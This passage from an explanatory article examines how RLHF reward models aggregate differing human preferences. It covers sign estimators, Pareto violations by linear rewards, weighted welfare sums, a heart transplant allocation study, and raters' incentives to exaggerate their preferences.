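The 70/30 example is asymmetric. The larger group is 1.2 above the average and the smaller group is 2.8 below it, so the sign estimator also selects the harmful switch. It fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, which is when adding up utilities differs most from counting votes.

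The method also recovers only the order of the average utilities (or, in the linear model, their direction), not their size. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Exact fitting is computationally hard, and in practice the researchers use a smooth approximation.

They tested it on the 200 simulated people described earlier, using 43,834 pairs of answers and without imposing symmetry. They measured the angle between the fitted list of feature values and the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated.

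| | Standard RLHF | Sign estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with 12 times the variance in preferences | 18% | 11% |

An angle of 41° is still large. If the pairs differed equally in all directions, the reward would put about 23% of them in the wrong order. The actual figure is much lower, presumably because most pairs in this collection differ in ways on which the fitted and true averages agree. A developer who used the same reward on other kinds of answers might see more errors.

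Aouad and colleagues also tried a method that tracks who made each comparison, sorts users into groups and fits a separate reward to each group. With two groups, it did better than standard RLHF but worse than the sign estimator. Its performance declined with three or five groups.

### Asking each person for more

Developers can also collect more information from each rater. Suppose everyone in the two populations with identical data makes the same comparison twice, with independent errors. In the 70/30 population, 37.5% of people pick the new answer both times. In the population where everyone gains 0.10, only 27.7% do. The difference shows that the first population contains firm supporters and firm opponents.

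Two answers about one pair still don't determine average utility, because other mixtures of users would produce the same percentages but a different average. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent papers that add assumptions, including that utilities are linear in known features. Under suitable conditions, two comparisons per person are then enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The developer could use that distribution to calculate the average, or to pursue a more egalitarian goal such as the product of utilities.

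Best-of-three choices can reveal differences in preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose raters see two short answers and one long one. In one population, everyone is indifferent among the three. In another, half of the people strongly prefer either short answer to the long one, and the other half strongly prefer the long one. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but when people choose among all three, the long answer gets a third of the choices in the first population and half in the second. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others that such choices can identify people's utilities almost completely, again under structural assumptions.

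The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is, for instance if people decide faster when one answer is much better for them. A developer can record this time without asking raters anything extra, but would have to distinguish quick choices that reflect strong preferences from careless clicks.

Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the training method uses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound on distortion still holds for any method that rarely chooses an answer that would lose a majority vote against every alternative. This includes RLHF and Nash learning. To do better, a method must sometimes choose one of these losing answers because a minority would gain so much from it.

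### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each answer's score can be set independently, as in the Borda proof, the fitted reward may weight people badly, but it always gives the higher score to an answer that everyone prefers to another. Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from an answer's features. In 2024, Luise Ge, Daniel Halpern and colleagues proved that when scores are linear in these features, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even if everyone prefers the second.

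Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe the counterexample in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. For illustration, the two features here are detail and warmth. Two thirds of raters like both equally, and one third care only about brevity, so their utility is minus the amount of detail. Each rater always picks the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Utility for two thirds | Utility for one third | Fitted score |
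| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and warm | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Medium and warm | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, reworded | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Just below 0 |

The two groups rank the first three answers in opposite orders, so the larger group's preferred answer wins each comparison by two to one. The best-fitting scores for these answers are therefore evenly spaced. Detail also rises in even steps, so a reward of about 0.47 per unit of detail matches those scores exactly, and including warmth would not improve the fit. Suppose each answer also has a near-identical paraphrase, and the paraphrase of the plain answer is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed. Everyone prefers it to the original. But such small differences barely affect the fit, so the reward still depends almost entirely on detail and ranks the paraphrase lower.

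This reward equals a weighted sum of the two groups' utilities only if the larger group has a weight of about 0 and the smaller a weight of −0.47. Any sum with positive weights would favour the paraphrase. Pooled training can therefore violate the Pareto principle, the premise of Harsanyi's theorem that rules out negative weights.

Ge and colleagues' proof covers a broad class of training objectives, including the usual Bradley-Terry one. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can fail even with a more flexible reward model, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their construction needs only three raters, with 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the network's parameters are suitably bounded. These proofs don't show how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous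 preference in practice.

With many raters, unanimous preferences will also be rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles and treats each one as a voter. A reward model could then give a higher score to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

The choice of comparisons can prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under some further assumptions, that linear rewards respect unanimity if the pairs differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. The normally distributed differences in Aouad and colleagues' analysis have a similar effect because they guarantee positive weights. In the example above, the large differences in detail dominate the fit, and adding more pairs that differ mainly in warmth would correct this.

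Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the comparisons as given and change the reward instead. They note that Ge and colleagues' proof contains an incorrect value, which can be fixed without affecting the theorem. Their method adds a separate correction to each answer's linear score and finds the smallest total correction that makes the reward follow every unanimous preference, and every majority preference when those don't form a cycle. Suppose three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can never put the middle answer first, but a correction of just over 1 can.

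A new answer has no correction, so its score comes only from the linear part of the reward. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On a dataset of real preferences that includes each rater's labels, the resulting linear reward reversed 16% fewer of these preferences than one fitted in the usual way.

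## How can separately estimated rewards be summed with chosen weights?

A developer who wants to choose the weights can keep each rater's comparisons separate and estimate a reward for each person or group. The developer then puts the rewards on a common scale, multiplies each one by a chosen weight, and trains the model on the total. Pooled training doesn't put the rewards on a common scale or apply chosen weights, so each person's weight depends on how predictably they answer.

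*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. Few raters make enough comparisons to fit a whole reward model, so the raters share the part that turns an answer into a short list of features, and only the importance of each feature differs from person to person. The method learns the features from everyone's comparisons, then uses each rater's own comparisons to estimate how much each feature matters to that rater. If there is too little data even for this, the developer can sort people into clusters and fit one reward to each cluster.

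### From a weighted average to a model

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from a fixed list of features and work out how much each person gains from the finished model compared with one that picks between two answers at random.

In the example about detail and formality, Ann gains 2 for each unit of detail and loses 1 for each unit of formality, and Bob gains 1 for each unit of formality. Suppose users send the chatbot two prompts equally often, and each prompt has two possible answers.

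| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra detail in the first answer | 1 | 1 |
| Extra formality in the first answer | 3 | −1 |
| Ann's gain from the first answer over the second | −1 | 3 |
| Bob's gain from the first answer over the second | 3 | −1 |

If the chatbot gives the first answer 90% of the time on prompt 1 and 60% of the time on prompt 2, it exceeds the coin by 0.4 and 0.1. We multiply each prompt's feature differences by these numbers and average the results, which gives 0.25 for detail and 0.55 for formality. This pair of numbers is the model's impact vector. In general, if $\alpha$ is the list of feature differences for a prompt and $p$ is the chance that the model gives the first answer, the impact vector is

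$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

A person's welfare is the dot product of the impact vector with their preferences. Ann's is 2 × 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.05, so she does slightly worse than she would with the coin, and Bob's is 0.55. Computing welfare prompt by prompt and then averaging gives the same numbers, because we can average over prompts and add up features in either order. Welfare depends on the reward model's parameters through the Bradley-Terry curve, but it is linear in the impact vector. The vector's two entries therefore summarise everything about the chatbot that matters to Ann and Bob, even if it answers millions of prompts.

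The best model follows from this linearity. Let $\theta_i$ be person $i$'s list of importances and $w_i$ their weight. The weighted sum of everyone's welfare is

$$\sum_i w_i (\theta_i \cdot \psi) = \Big(\sum_i w_i \theta_i\Big) \cdot \psi$$

The developer can therefore maximise the sum by imagining one person whose preferences are the weighted average, and having the model always give the answer that person prefers. With equal weights, the average of Ann's and Bob's preferences is 1 for detail and 0 for formality. The chatbot should give the first answer to both prompts, and Ann and Bob then each gain 0.5. If Bob's weight is 0.8 and Ann's is 0.2, the average is 0.4 for detail and 0.6 for formality. The chatbot switches to the second answer on prompt 2, so Bob gains 1 and Ann loses 1.

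A developer could also reach the same target with an ordinary pooled training run if each label records who gave it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this can be done by weighting the raters differently on each comparison. If Ann's and Bob's rewards are weighted equally, the imaginary average person would pick the first answer to prompt 1 about 73% of the time. Ann picks it 27% of the time and Bob 95%, so pooling their labels equally gives 61%. Giving Bob's labels 68% of the weight on this prompt brings the figure to 73%, and Ann's labels need the same share on prompt 2. The person with more at stake in a comparison gets the extra weight, and the developer can calculate that weight only after estimating both people's rewards.

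### Four tests on human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to the four datasets mentioned earlier, which cover kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems, and choices between two chatbot responses. In the trolley problems, participants chose which group of characters a driverless car should spare. The researchers checked each participant's fitted importances against choices left out of the fitting.

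| Data | People in the check | Comparisons each | Held-back choices predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 87.8% |
| Food distribution | 19 | 45 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 200 | 69 | 60.1% |
| Chatbot responses | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% |

The estimates for the trolley problems are poor compared with guessing, which would be right half the time, and adding them together carries their errors into the total. The kidney estimates are nearly as good as they could be, since participants who saw the same question twice changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Adding squared features improved both measures of fit only in the kidney data, and even there, treating preferences as linear lost only 1.1% of achievable welfare.

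The researchers then compared the equally weighted optimum with pooled RLHF, a method that follows a randomly chosen participant, and a version of the optimum that limits how much anyone can lose. In the chatbot data, some people did worse than a coin toss under each of the first three methods. Under the optimum, people lose if their preferences oppose the average on the prompts users send. If every prompt were like prompt 1, equal weights would leave Ann 0.5 below the coin toss and Bob 1.5 above it. People with small estimated importances are also more likely to lose, because they barely affect the average. In both the trolley and chatbot data, many people have opposing preferences about the same feature.

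Setting a minimum for everyone's welfare prevented the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and a higher minimum lowered it more. Protecting a few people caused most of this drop. Leaving any one of them out of the data would have made everyone else better off, because the model would no longer have had to meet the minimum for that person. An ordinary sum sets no minimum, so it allows these people's losses.

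### Putting people's answers on a common scale

These sums use the fitted importances without rescaling them, so a participant who answers consistently has more influence. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) instead gives everyone's preferences the same overall size. In this study, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people how the United States should allocate donor hearts.

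Participants compared results for the whole transplant system instead of pairs of patients. Each option had six outcomes, including extra years of life per donated heart (9.7 in one option and 10.4 in the other, for example), survival rates on the waiting list, transplant rates and travel distances. The researchers think people should say what the system ought to achieve and let a computer work out which patient should get which heart.

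The questions adapted to each person's answers. In the first phase, the program kept track of every set of weights on the six outcomes that fitted the answers so far, and asked about two options that would score equally under a set near the middle. Either answer ruled out a large part of the remaining sets. If 30 such questions weren't enough, the program had the participant rank small samples from a list of millions of candidates, and used each ranking to eliminate many more. Participants answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. Another 22 people gave up before the end.

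The fitted weights predicted 80% of the clear preferences that participants expressed in ten further questions. Among the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers, and the best language model given those explanations predicted 79.2%.

#### What unit length assumes

Before averaging, Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each person's six weights to unit length, so that their squares add up to 1. Some scaling is unavoidable, since doubling all of a person's weights changes none of their choices, but there are other ways to do it. The weights themselves could add up to 1, for example. Suppose Ann cares only about years of life, and Bob cares equally about years of life and access for disadvantaged patients:

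| Scaling | Ann's weights | Bob's weights | Average | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights add up to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| Squares add up to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.85 and 0.35 | 2.4 to 1 |

A policy that gives up 0.10 on the scale for years of life to gain 0.27 on the scale for access fails under the first scaling and passes under the second. Scaling to unit length gives more total weight to people who care about many outcomes than to people who care about one. It also assumes that a change of the same size, in the direction each person likes best, benefits everyone equally. The participants' answers neither support nor contradict this assumption.

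The size of a change also depends on the range the researchers gave each outcome, such as 5 to 22 for years of life and 0 to 1,000 for miles. If the range for years of life were twice as wide, the ratio under unit length would fall from 2.4 to 2.1 in the original units, even though Ann and Bob had not changed their minds. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging requires a common scale and that theirs is one of several options.

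The average weights, rescaled to add up to 1, were 0.37 for years of life, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the share of patients who get a heart within a year, and 0.10 or less for each of the others. The researchers trained an allocation policy on the resulting utility, using records from January to March 2019, and tested it on records from the rest of that year.

| | Current US policy | Most years of life first | Trained policy | Perfect foresight |
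| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Average utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

Zilberstein and colleagues report that the current policy achieves 66% of the best possible utility and the trained policy 95%. These percentages depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would change them to 89% and 98%. The share of the possible improvement over the current policy doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. The trained policy achieves 84% of that improvement, and giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years achieves 77%. Most of the improvement therefore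 comes from counting years of life, which nearly any reasonable set of weights would include.

These weights may not represent the whole population's, because the researchers recruited through academic communities and more than half of the participants had doctorates. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the expected loss from averaging over a sample instead of the whole population shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, but this result holds only for random samples.

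### Doing without a common scale

Because the unit of each person's reward is arbitrary, some researchers prefer not to compare the sizes of people's rewards. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) proposes voting over policies instead. A policy's score for Ann is the share of all possible policies that she considers worse, measured by volume because there are infinitely many policies. Adding everyone's scores for a policy gives its Borda count, which stays the same if Ann's reward is doubled.

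The shares depend on which other policies are possible, so the method still needs a reference set. Ann's share rises quickly where many policies are almost equally good for her and slowly where few are, so it isn't a linear function of her expected reward. A society that adds up the shares therefore won't in general rank prospects by expected utility, which Harsanyi's framework requires.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, advise engineers to decide what they can compare before they choose a formula. Their example is a power grid that can't take all the electricity its users' solar panels produce, so the operator has to cut some of them off. If the operator knows how much each user loses per unit cut, a sum makes sense. If these losses are unknown and differ between users, they recommend maximising the product of people's gains over being cut off completely,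 because the result then doesn't depend on the unit chosen for each user. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, the rule should protect the user in the worst position. They want designers to state in the specification what they assume can be compared, and a developer who adds up fitted rewards could do the same.

### Gaining by exaggeration

Once strength of preference counts, people have a reason to overstate it. A rater in a comparison study can do so without naming a number, because someone who would honestly pick an answer 73% of the time can pick it 95% of the time, which raises the fitted score gap from 1.0 to 2.9. For pooled RLHF, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a person always gains by multiplying their true preferences by a number above 1, and that a larger number brings a larger gain. Their proof assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as raters saw in training.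 Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where people give extreme scores to pull the average their way.

Even when everyone's weights are scaled to the same total, a person can still gain by misreporting them. Suppose Ann's true weights on two outcomes are 0.6 and 0.4 and Bob's are 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.4 and 0.6. If Ann claims to care only about the first outcome, the average becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which matches her true weights, so the developer trains the model she wants. Contractors with no stake in the result have little reason to do this, but users or interest groups whose ratings influence a public system have a reason to.

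A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of such methods that count only which answer each person prefers and choose the answer to each prompt by some form of vote. A person's vote can only move the result towards the answer they name, so they do best to name the one they prefer. One of these methods, random dictatorship, draws a person at random for each prompt and gives the answer they would choose. A single model can imitate the draw by varying its answers, giving each person the same expected welfare as the draw would, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Pooled RLHF becomes random dictatorship when every rater always picks their preferred answer and has the same share of the labels on every prompt, because no rater can then exaggerate the strength of their preferences any further.

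The price is that these methods ignore how much people have at stake. In the 70/30 example, random dictatorship gives the harmful new answer 70% of the time and so does worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the share of achievable welfare it can lose. In their data the losses were moderate, and smaller where people agreed more:

| Data | Average split between majority and minority | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
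| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 71 to 29 | 41.8% |

They measured these losses against a sum, treating the fitted strengths of preference as accurate. If some of those strengths reflect how carefully people clicked more than how strongly they felt, the true losses could be larger or smaller.

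Another possibility, which Park and colleagues borrow from auction theory, is to have raters bear a cost that depends on what they report, set so that each rater does best by reporting honestly. Their rule still maximises total welfare, but it requires costs that mean the same to everyone. If the cost were money, a rich rater could buy influence more easily than a poor one. Hall and colleagues suggest using measurements where they exist, since nobody can misreport a meter reading. But a meter that records how much electricity someone lost doesn't measure how much the loss bothered them.

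### Weights chosen before or after the options

The floors under people's welfare also affect the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model which maximises the sum subject to floors also maximises a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone the floor protects. This resembles Harsanyi's conclusion, but the extra weight is a by-product of the calculation, and the developer learns its size only after finding the best model for a particular set of prompts.

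If the developer can choose among policies at random, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards, as with the cake-dividing robot. Harsanyi's theorem is a much stronger result, because the same weights must fit society's ranking of every prospect.

Suppose Ann and Bob use a legal chatbot and a medical chatbot equally often. For each chatbot, the developer can choose any of three policies or a mixture of them.

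| Policy | Legal: Ann, Bob | Medical: Ann, Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High total | 10, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Equal | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Low total | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

The developer maximises the sum for each chatbot but requires that everyone get at least 4, which forces the equal policy both times. For the legal chatbot, that policy maximises a weighted sum if Bob's weight is between three and four times Ann's. With less weight on Bob, the high-total policy has the largest weighted sum, and with more, the low-total policy does. For the medical chatbot, Ann's weight must be between three and four times Bob's. The developer can find suitable weights for either chatbot, but no single pair fits both.

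The inconsistency leaves both Ann and Bob worse off. They get 4 from each chatbot, whereas the high-total policies would give each of them 10 from one and 2 from the other, an average of 6. Equal weights, fixed in advance, would have led to those policies.

A floor on each person's average across both chatbots would avoid the problem here, since the average of 6 is above the floor of 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues set their floors this way, over all the prompts a model will face. But when the mix of prompts changes, different people may need protection, and the extra weights then change too. Two releases of the same chatbot could therefore treat the same prompt differently, even though the same people use both and want the same things. A developer who wants Harsanyi's sum must choose the weights first and keep them from one release to the next, even when someone falls below the floor.
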